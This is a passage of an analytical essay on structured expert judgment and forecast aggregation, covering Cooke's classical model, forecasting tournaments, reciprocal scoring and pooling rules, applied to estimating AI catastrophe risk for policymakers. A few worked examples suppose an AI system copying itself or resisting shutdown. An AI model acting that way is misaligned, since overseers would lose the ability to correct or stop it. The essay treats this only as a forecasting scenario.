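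In theory, the scores also need a cut-off so that experts who want the most influence do best, in the long run, by stating what they really believe. The *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* states this requirement in setting out the formulas for a study of invasive fish.

### How the weights perform on new questions

The main evidence for the method comes from its developers. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, as measured by the product of statistical accuracy and information.

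That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because it tests the weights on the same questions used to set them. A fair test would use the target questions, but their answers usually aren't known in time. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, scored both pools on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that one-sided would have a probability of about 0.001.

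The performance-weighted pool's advantage also shrank on the held-out questions. In a typical study, it scored 3.4 times as high as the equal-weighted pool within the sample, but only 1.4 times as high on the held-out questions, where the ratio ranged from 0.44 in the worst study to 7.5 in the best.

This remaining advantage comes entirely from information. On the held-out questions, performance weighting gave pools with about twice the information of equal weighting, but only about three-quarters of its statistical accuracy. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies and found the same tradeoff. Performance weighting did better in 42 of them, with an average statistical accuracy of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting. Neither figure is bad, since a perfectly calibrated source would average about 0.5. Doubling the information roughly halves the width of the 90% range. That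 may suit an engineer, but it is less useful to a legislature worried about a rare disaster, because the disaster lies in the tail of the distribution and the narrower range is somewhat more likely to leave it out.

Individual experts did worse than the pools. Colson and Cooke (2018) found in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. In the larger set of 49 studies, about three-quarters of the 530 experts scored below 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. These experts were answering questions about their own fields, so a witness's credentials are weak evidence that their probabilities are good.

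To find out how much of the difference between experts could be luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating artificial experts from the answers of several real ones. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They concluded that some experts are better than others in most panels, though in perhaps a fifth of the studies the differences could be noise.

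Researchers outside Cooke's circle have had more mixed results. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) applied Cooke's model to 58 people who had forecast the answers to 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a reef would find. Only 23 of them were statistically accurate. Performance weighting could improve on equal weighting but was not guaranteed to. Hemming and colleagues left decision-makers to judge whether the improvement justified the time and effort.

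### The objections of Clemen and of Lin and Cheng

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report honestly on each question, and how the method performs on questions outside the test. The formulas reward honesty only in the long run and over a whole set of answers, but a real test has about ten questions. Hemming and colleagues point out that an expert whose median is exactly right on nine questions out of ten can also fail, because the model counts an exact hit as falling in the second bin. If the remaining answer falls in the first bin, the counts across the four bins are 1, 9, 0, 0, which gives a statistical accuracy of about 0.003.

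Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, rejects the alternative of scoring each answer separately and adding up the scores, using an example of two weather forecasters. Both give probabilities of rain for 1,000 days, using each of ten levels from 5% to 95% a hundred times. For the first, it rains exactly as often as forecast, while for the second, it never rains on the days given less than 50% and always rains on the days given more. A standard rule that scores day by day gives the badly calibrated second forecaster a better score (0.835) than the well-calibrated first (0.665).

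Cooke takes this as proof that such rules reward the wrong thing. But many people would prefer the second forecaster, since anyone who noticed the pattern would know every day whether to take an umbrella. The example shows that calibration and the ability to tell cases apart are different skills, and a client has to decide which one it wants.

Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke checked half of these results and confirmed them. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, used the same technique on 40 studies. The score for performance weighting dropped considerably, and it no longer clearly beat equal weighting, though both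 methods beat the best single expert. Lin and Cheng doubted that the advantage of performance weighting was worth the effort of writing and scoring seed questions.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another thinks 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. Both predicted the tosses equally well, so they get equal weight, and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool's chance of heads rises to 68%. The test then scores the pool on the missing tail, which the pool gives only a 32% chance. The same happens with every toss, because removing a result always helps whoever predicted it badly. Over all ten tosses, the pools tested this way give the results about a hundredth of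 the probability that the original pool gives them.

This is a good objection to the technique. Cooke also ran a test without the flaw, splitting the seed questions of 13 studies in half and using each half to predict the other. Performance weighting won in 20 of 26 runs. Colson and Cooke add that Lin and Cheng's figures differ substantially from those in the original studies, and that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software. But the critics were right that the early results overstated the method's advantage, as the drop from 3.4 to 1.4 in Colson and Cooke's own analysis confirms.

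Ten questions are also very few for ranking experts. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, calculated how often chance would reverse the order of two experts, one perfectly calibrated and the other so overconfident that only 60% of the true values fall inside the expert's 90% ranges. The overconfident expert gets the higher statistical accuracy score 14% of the time with ten seed questions and 24% of the time with five. If the overconfidence is milder, with 80% of the true values inside the ranges, even 50 questions are not enough to tell the two experts apart reliably.

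The weights can therefore depend heavily on the choice of questions. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the atmosphere, the leading expert had 77% of the weight, based on 23 test questions. Removing a single question could lower this to 41% or raise it to 100%, depending on the question.

### When seed questions share a cause

The formula for statistical accuracy treats each seed question as a separate piece of evidence. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows how this goes wrong when the questions are related. In one of the published studies Calleo examined, experts estimated the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight world regions. If attacks surged worldwide that year, an expert who did not foresee the surge would guess too low for region after region, and the model would count that one mistake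 as up to eight errors.

In Calleo's simulations, 2.9% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 when they answered ten unrelated questions. With ten closely related questions, the share rose to as much as 14.3%, and with a hundred it reached 68%. Asking more related questions makes the problem worse because it adds apparent evidence faster than real evidence. This most affects experts with honest but general knowledge, who know less about each case and so depend more on the shared trend.

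Calleo corrects for this by dividing the number of seed questions by a "design effect", which is 1 when the questions are unrelated and grows as they overlap. He estimated it for three published studies. The 21 questions in a study of political violence carried about as much information as 11 unrelated ones. The 18 in a study of terrorism and conflict were equivalent to about 13, and the 20 in a study of oil and economic growth to about 11. These estimates depend on how the analyst defines similarity between questions. Under other reasonable definitions, the 21 questions on political violence were equivalent to as few as 8 or as many as 15.

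The correction changed the assessments of some experts. In the oil study, the classical model had given all the weight to one expert, whose statistical accuracy was only 0.011. After the correction, this expert scored 0.107, above the usual threshold, and a second expert received 16.5% of the weight. In the study of political violence, 15 experts had all scored below 0.001, but their corrected scores were still poor.

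Related questions may also have made experts in general look worse calibrated than they are. Calleo recalculated the calibration scores of 453 experts from 45 older studies, 75% of whom had scored below 0.05. That share falls to 61% with an assumed design effect of 1.5, and to 53% with a design effect of 2. Poor calibration is still common after a generous correction, but the share of poorly calibrated experts may be closer to half than to three-quarters.

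An earlier defence of the formula, in the material on invasive carp, treats independence as something the client wants from experts rather than an assumption about them. The client needs experts who don't have to learn from their mistakes during the test. This defence holds in the case of an expert whose ranges are always too narrow, but it doesn't answer Calleo's objection. He shows that even an expert who makes perfect use of the available information will be wrong on several questions together when something unforeseen affects them all.

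In the simulations, however, pools with the fairer, corrected weights did about as well on new questions as pools with the original weights, or slightly worse. The original formula was too harsh on everyone, but the experts it penalized most were mostly the bad ones. A committee would need the correction if it wanted to say publicly that a particular witness had failed the test, but would need it less if it only wanted a pooled estimate.

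### A volcano, a lake and the ice sheets

The longest public use of the method was on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where a volcano began erupting in 1995. Cooke and colleagues describe the classical model as a key decision-support procedure there from 1995 to 2018. The volcano observatory ran it as a continuing programme, and many of the same experts served on successive panels. Colson and Cooke left these panels out of their 33 studies because their statistical analysis required each panel to have different experts.

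In a study of Lake Erie, 11 panellists assessed what might happen if Asian carp established themselves in the lake. The panellists came from universities, American and Canadian public agencies and Ontario's commercial fishing association. Their 15 seed questions included the weight of walleye in the lake in 2011, the share of fish in the diet of yellow perch, and how many kilograms of carp were caught in two stretches of waterway in 2012. The organisers published the panellists' names and scores but did not say which score belonged to whom.

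Statistical accuracy ranged from 0.000002 to 0.76, and nine of the 11 experts scored above 0.05, which is unusually good. The classical model gave all the weight to one person:

| | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 4 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Expert 8 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expert 9 | 0.53 | 1.29 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Equal-weighted pool of all 11 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.09 | – |

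Experts 8 and 9 had higher products than expert 4 but got no weight, because the cut-off applies to statistical accuracy alone and the pool scored best when the cut-off excluded everyone except expert 4. Removing any one seed question still left expert 4 with all the weight. On held-out questions, performance weighting scored twice as high as equal weighting. But by Cooke's own calculations, 15 questions are too few to show that an expert who scores 0.76 is better calibrated than one who scores 0.62.

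The panels on ice sheets, whose melting raises sea levels, were less stable. The 2018 panel had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using every combination of 13 questions, 560 in all. Eight experts received some weight in at least one combination, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. In an earlier panel of ten experts on the same subject, performance weighting scored 12% lower than equal weighting on held-out questions. This was one of seven studies, out of 33, in which performance weighting scored lower.

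A legislature would find it hard to defend an estimate that came entirely from one anonymous person, especially if someone else would have been chosen with three different questions. It could avoid this by setting the cut-off low enough to leave every expert with some weight. Cooke notes that Willy Aspinall, who worked on the Montserrat panels, prefers this approach. Cooke considers it inconsistent with the theory but says it has worked well in practice. In Calleo's simulations, weights with no cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weighting, while weights with the optimised cut-off gained little or nothing.

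Even with a low cut-off, the method requires much more from experts than the AI surveys did. Cooke and colleagues recommend individual interviews or supervised meetings, and discourage mailing a questionnaire to a large group and hoping enough people reply. By that standard, the AI Impacts survey was not structured expert judgment.

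## Whether accuracy on near-term questions carries over to catastrophe

The classical model tests experts on questions from their own field. A legislature could instead give the most weight to people with good forecasting records on any subject, which in the 2022 tournament would mean preferring the superforecasters' median of 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%. Doing so assumes that analysts can measure short-range accuracy, that this accuracy reflects a general skill at judging probabilities, and that the same skill works for catastrophes that may be decades away. There is good evidence for the first assumption but little for the third.

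### What the forecasting tournaments measured

Superforecasters earned the name in tournaments on world politics and economics sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The tournaments used the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports the results for more than 400 questions over four years. The programme that found the superforecasters had average scores 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock helped run that programme, but IARPA oversaw the scoring. According to *the forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the programme, it takes about 100 questions to separate consistently accurate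 people from lucky ones.

The questions ranged from the fall of the Assad government to bond yields and naval clashes in the South China Sea, so the skill covers more than one subject. But it may cover only part of the probability scale, because the organisers chose events they judged between 10% and 90% likely. In a reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, who had called the programme a "masquerade", Tetlock and colleagues conceded much of the point about rare events. They see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and they say nobody has tested whether teams of superforecasters can handle extreme risks.

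A test of that kind would need a huge number of questions. Suppose 100 unrelated events each have a 0.1% chance of happening. There is about a 90% chance that none of them happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0.1% every time gets almost the same score as one who said 0.01%, even though the second was wrong by a factor of ten. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, admitted to a more basic problem when he told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*: "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

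Evidence about long horizons is also scarce, partly because, as Open Philanthropy notes, many old forecasts are too vague to score. The best available comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists about the spread of nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 also about changes to national borders. The specialists were more accurate on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where they had no advantage even at short range and where accuracy fell faster with time. Some skill therefore seems to last for decades, but in this study it came from knowing the subject, which is a reason to keep listening to experts.

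Tetlock and colleagues then scored the forecasts again as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. So even a 25-year record depends on whether a single disaster occurred. The study was also small and its participants were rushed, and the researchers offer it as a starting point for further work.

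### The 2022 tournament, three years on

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

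Individual participants, however, were no more accurate than the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that the median beat the trend rule.

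Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results of three language model tests and of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
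| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

All four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected. If that one surprise decided all four questions, they are worth about as much as a single question, and they favour the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios would give a factor of about 65, but that treats the outcomes as independent. Calleo found the same problem with related seed questions. The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on some questions about climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost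 was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, but were closer to the truth only about AI.

A forecaster can be right about the speed of AI progress and wrong about its danger. Faster progress would bring forward any risk that advanced AI poses, so the superforecasters' underestimate of that speed is a reason to raise estimates of catastrophe that assumed slow progress. But it is weak evidence about whether advanced AI systems would try to kill people or could succeed.

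The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-range questions held different views on extinction. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A committee therefore can't cite this tournament as evidence that better forecasters worry either more or less about AI.

The result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging extinction risk, though. It takes about a hundred questions to identify skill, and the tournament had only thirty-eight. Much of the difference between individuals was therefore probably luck, which pulls a correlation toward zero. Nearly everyone in the tournament was also a fairly good forecaster, so comparing them can't show whether good and poor forecasters see the risk differently.

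Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the tournament participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when there was little risk of being proved wrong soon. That may be so, but someone who sincerely thinks, as Hubinger does, that today's systems are safe and later ones won't be would make the same kind of forecasts.

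### What a decade without catastrophe would show

Waiting for the outcome will not settle the dispute in time to be useful. Suppose a committee finds two forecasters equally credible, a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe over the next decade at 0.1% and another who puts it at 10%. The committee's estimate is the average, 5.05%. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, the odds in the sceptic's favour rise by the factor of 1.11 calculated earlier, and the committee's confidence in the sceptic rises from 50% to 52.6%. If both forecasters repeat their figures for the following decade, the committee's estimate falls only to 4.8%.

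At that rate, the odds would take about 22 decades without a catastrophe to reach ten to one in the sceptic's favour. A single catastrophe that left survivors would shift the odds toward the other forecaster by a factor of 100, enough to cancel 44 decades without one. The tournament's two median estimates for extinction by 2100 are even harder to tell apart this way, because if AI has not caused extinction by then, the odds will have shifted from the AI experts toward the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

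### Questions that resolve early

Since the outcome itself comes too late, researchers have looked for events in the next few years that would show who is on the right track. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose arranging such events in a conditional tree. Forecasters state how likely a catastrophe would be if an earlier event happens and how likely it would be if the event doesn't happen. In their illustration, the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%, depending on how well AI writes software by 2030 and how fast the economy grows by 2045. Starting the tree with whether the Red Sox win the World Series would tell nobody anything. The paper measures how informative an event *A* is about a catastrophe *X* with an evidence ratio:

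evidence ratio = |average P(*X* if *A*) − average P(*X* if not *A*)| ÷ average disagreement among forecasters on each branch

Disagreement here is the standard deviation of the forecasts, and the full formula adds a small constant to it. The ratio is high when *A* would change the estimates a great deal and forecasters agree on what it would mean. *A* must also have a reasonable chance of happening. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is nearly useless. A naval skirmish that kills a few sailors is much more likely, though it would change the estimates less.

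This difficulty arose in the 2023 study of concerned and sceptical forecasters, which asked whether AI would copy itself and avoid being shut down by 2030. Rodriguez and Harris report that the sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if the answer was yes. But they gave a yes only about a 1% chance. A consistent sceptic with those figures would lower the estimate only to about 0.09% after a no, so the more likely answer would barely change it.

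Early questions test forecasters better when the two sides give them different probabilities. One such question from the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Bostrom affirms it, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99 divided by 0.91). Either result would again be evidence mainly about the speed of progress. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how quickly the link between early events and distant outcomes weakens, and that choosing the events is a matter of judgement.

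### Predicting other forecasters

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that paying experts for accurate forecasts of catastrophe also gives them an incentive to put the risk at zero, because they can collect the reward only if there is no catastrophe. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem by paying immediately. The organiser divides people with good forecasting records into separate teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The closer the prediction, the larger the prize.

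The method relies on forecasters expecting one another to look for the truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. All three could win without doing any work by writing zero. But if one of them always researches the question, the other two know it, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number, the other two have to do the research as well to match it.

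In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants answered ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases on June 30, less than four weeks away. The researchers promised one group prizes for accuracy, another group prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group prizes by lottery. On the main measure, which expresses errors relative to the control group's average, the median score was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the control group (lower is better). On a second measure, which also considered the ranges people gave, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than rewards for accuracy.

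This shows that predicting good forecasters can motivate people as much as predicting the world does. Lehmann objects that it was not a full test of reciprocal scoring, because participants predicted a panel of superforecasters rather than a group like their own. They may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth, and its members had been promised prizes for real accuracy. Two teams of skilled forecasters predicting each other on extinction would have no such tie to the truth, and might also be better at colluding. In a second study, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters used the method to estimate how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, but nobody could observe what would have happened under each policy, so the study demonstrated the procedure without testing its accuracy.

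The method also gives an expert a reason to leave out anything the other team is unlikely to know. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding some fact, there is only about a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This works for an obscure article that anyone might come across, but not for unpublished results known only to staff at one AI company. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check and concluded that the evidence was still too sparse and weak to recommend them for policy.

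Even if everyone takes part honestly, agreement between skilled groups is not evidence that they are right if they share the same mistake. Karger and colleagues warn that convergence "may reflect shared misconceptions". On the Olympiad question, for example, a forecaster who predicted in 2022 that superforecasters would give AI about a 2% chance of gold by 2025 would have earned an excellent reciprocal score, even though the result three years later showed that the estimate was poor.

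A poor reciprocal score is not evidence of error either. Karger and colleagues found that, in the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Anyone who holds an unusual view and assumes that others share it will score poorly, whether or not the view is correct.

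## Combining several estimates into one

Test questions and forecasting records give a committee little basis for choosing one expert on AI catastrophe over another, so it will usually have to combine their estimates. Suppose five experts answer the same question, with the same threshold of harm and deadline, and give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Depending on the rule the committee uses to combine them, the result can be below 1% or above 15%.

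### Median, linear pool and logarithmic pool

The median of the five estimates is 5%. If every expert has the same weight, the linear pool, which is the weighted average used in the classical model, is the ordinary mean, 15.2%. The expert at 50% contributes 10 of those 15.2 percentage points, and the expert at 0.1% contributes 0.02.

The logarithmic pool averages the odds by multiplying them. With equal weights, the formula for *n* experts is:

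pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/*n*)

The five experts' odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives odds of 1 to 23.7, which is a probability of 4.0%.

| Rule | All five experts | Without the 50% expert | Without the 0.1% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 3% | 12.5% |
| Linear pool | 15.2% | 6.5% | 19% |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.0% | 1.9% | 9.7% |

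The invitation list therefore matters about as much as the rule. Losing one witness at either end can halve or double the result.

Tiny probabilities affect the logarithmic pool far more than the linear pool. If the most sceptical expert lowers their estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the linear pool barely changes, but the logarithmic pool falls from 4.0% to 1.0%. If that expert answers zero, the logarithmic pool is zero whatever the other four think. Some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did answer zero, so anyone who uses a logarithmic pool on such answers has to decide beforehand how to handle zeros.

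*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which this sensitivity is an advantage. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed a 0.04% chance, splitting the rest equally between the other two. Another expert does the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, to which the logarithmic pool gives 94.6% and the linear pool only 50%. A very low probability should count for a lot when the expert has strong evidence for it, as these two do. It is much less clear that anyone who gives AI extinction a one-in-a-million chance has comparable evidence.

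Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the right rule depends on what the experts know and what the combined figure is for. They defend the linear pool as a fair way to represent everyone's opinion, but not as a way to make the best use of the experts' evidence. They favour the logarithmic pool when the experts all have the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it. Lohn (2026) also recommends the logarithmic pool for this situation in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, such as when two experts read the same articles about AI risk and reach different conclusions.

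Another argument for the linear pool does not depend on fairness. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, knows nothing about the subject and can't tell which expert to trust. If exactly one expert has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be that one, the rules of probability give the mean, 5.5%. The logarithmic pool would give 3.2%. Likewise, a committee that thinks one of its five witnesses is right, but has no idea which, should use the mean of their estimates, 15.2%. The median has no comparable justification. Its main advantage is that no single extreme answer can move it far.

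### Extremizing

Averaging can waste information when experts have different evidence. In another of Neyman's examples, two experts estimate the probability that a coin of completely unknown bias will land heads on its next toss. Each has seen one earlier toss come up heads, and so gives a probability of 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the combined estimate should also be 2/3. If they saw different tosses, they have seen two heads between them, and the combined estimate should be 3/4, but any kind of average would still give 2/3.

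Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled figure further in the direction the evidence has moved it. The analyst usually raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the probability away from 50%. A power of 1.5 lowers the five experts' logarithmic pool from 4.0% to 0.86%, and a power of 2 lowers it to 0.18%, which is below four of the five estimates.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give another reason to make a combined forecast more extreme, which applies to the mean but not to the median. An expert who thinks the risk is about 1% can state a figure that is many points too high but only about one point too low. Random errors near the ends of the scale therefore pull the mean toward 50%. This is a reason to suspect that a mean of 15.2% is too high, even if the experts have no private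 evidence.

Extremizing, or pushing a combined estimate away from 50%, makes sense only if the experts would have said 50% before seeing their evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance has evidence for rain. If several forecasters reach 40% from different evidence, the combined estimate should be above 40%, but extremizing from 50% would push it below 40%.

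The same problem could reverse the result for AI. Suppose the five experts all started at 1%, perhaps because new technologies have never destroyed humanity. Their evidence has then, on balance, raised their pooled estimate to 4.0%, and extremizing with a power of 1.5 raises it further, to 7.9%. If they started at 10% instead, the same calculation lowers the pooled estimate from 4.0% to 2.5%.

| Assumed starting point | Logarithmic pool | Extremized with a power of 1.5 |
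|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0% | 0.86% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 7.9% |

Dietrich and List also describe the extreme case, in which the experts share a starting point but none of their other evidence overlaps. The correct method is then what they call multiplicative pooling, which adds up the experts' evidence instead of averaging it. For the five experts, this gives a probability of about 1 in 7.5 million if they started at 50%, and 93% if they started at 1%. Neither figure is believable, but the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the starting point, which experts on AI risk have never agreed on and surveys don't ask for.

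Extremizing is also unjustified when the experts have mostly the same evidence. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), an analyst can simply average the forecasts of people who work closely together, and should extremize more as their information overlaps less. Lichtendahl and colleagues add that experts often have similar training and use similar models, and that if they share information the decision-maker lacks, the best combined forecast may even be closer to the starting point than the average is.

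People who estimate AI risk have largely read the same arguments and test results. Staff at AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but five witnesses from one company would mostly know the same things. A committee that extremizes the pooled estimate from 4.0% to 0.86% would be treating shared reading as independent confirmation that the risk is low.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

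Suppose that, after the five experts have given their estimates, a laboratory demonstrates that one of its AI systems can resist being shut down. All five agree that this result is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each expert should multiply their odds of catastrophe by four. The committee can then pool the experts' updated estimates, or it can multiply the odds from the original pooled estimate by four.

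| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| Logarithmic pool | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Median | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized from 50% with a power of 1.5 | 3.3% | 6.5% |

A rule that gives the same answer either way is externally Bayesian. The logarithmic pool always has this property, because multiplying every expert's odds by four multiplies the pooled odds by four. The median has it for a yes-or-no question with an odd number of experts, since updating doesn't change who is in the middle. Extremizing destroys it. As *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains, the weights in the logarithmic pool have to add up to one, and raising the result to a power of 1.5 makes them add up to 1.5. (Lohn describes external Bayesianity as a matter of the order in which an analyst combines the experts, but it concerns the order of pooling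 and updating.)

Dietrich and List point out that a rule without this property can be manipulated. With the linear pool, a company or campaign group that knew about the shutdown result could move the committee's figure by more than 11 percentage points just by choosing whether to release the result before or after the experts answered.

The logarithmic pool has a different weakness, which is that whoever decides how finely to divide the question can lower the answer. Suppose one expert gives a 9% chance of catastrophe through deliberate misuse of AI and 1% through loss of control, while another gives 1% and 9%. Assuming the two catastrophes can't both happen, each expert's total is 10%, and pooling the totals gives 10% under either rule. If the committee instead pools the three possibilities (misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe) and then adds up the first two, the linear pool still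 gives 10%, but the logarithmic pool gives 6.25%.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a proof that no formula can avoid both problems. It also reports the objection that a pooled figure needn't behave like one person's belief, because it isn't one. The objection is fair in theory, but a committee still has to guard against manipulation. If it uses the linear pool, it should set a date after which new evidence requires asking the experts again. If it uses the logarithmic pool, it should settle the list of outcomes before anyone answers.

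### How the rules performed on real forecasts

In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021), Jaime Sevilla compared the rules on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. In the second column, newer forecasts count for more.

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear pool) | 0.138 | 0.122 |
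| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized from the base rate of 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

The logarithmic pool beat the mean and the median, and extremizing improved it further. But giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than switching from the mean to the logarithmic pool. A committee that combines a figure from 2023 with one from 2026 may gain more by asking the expert behind the older figure to update it than by changing its formula.

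The best result had some help from hindsight, because the 36% is the share of these same questions that turned out to be "yes", which nobody could have known exactly in advance. Neyman, whose theoretical work with Tim Roughgarden inspired the method, warned Sevilla that it is unclear what the starting point means for such forecasts. Neyman added that the amount of extremizing should ultimately come from data, but no such data can exist for human extinction.

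Earlier studies support the same conclusion. Neyman cites work from 2014 in which the logarithmic pool typically beat the linear pool on real forecasts and extremizing improved the results further. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested a more flexible method on algorithms' forecasts of mortgage defaults and defective used cars, and it was more accurate than existing methods. In all these cases, analysts could learn from many outcomes how far to adjust the average. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, distinguish such customised methods, which need records of past performance, from general-purpose ones like simple averaging. Only the general-purpose methods are available for AI catastrophe.

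When the 2022 tournament was scored in 2025, the median forecast was more accurate than individual participants' forecasts. This is the most recent evidence, and it supports combining estimates over relying on one favoured witness. It doesn't show which method of combining them would be best for a rare disaster, where the mean and the logarithmic pool differ most.

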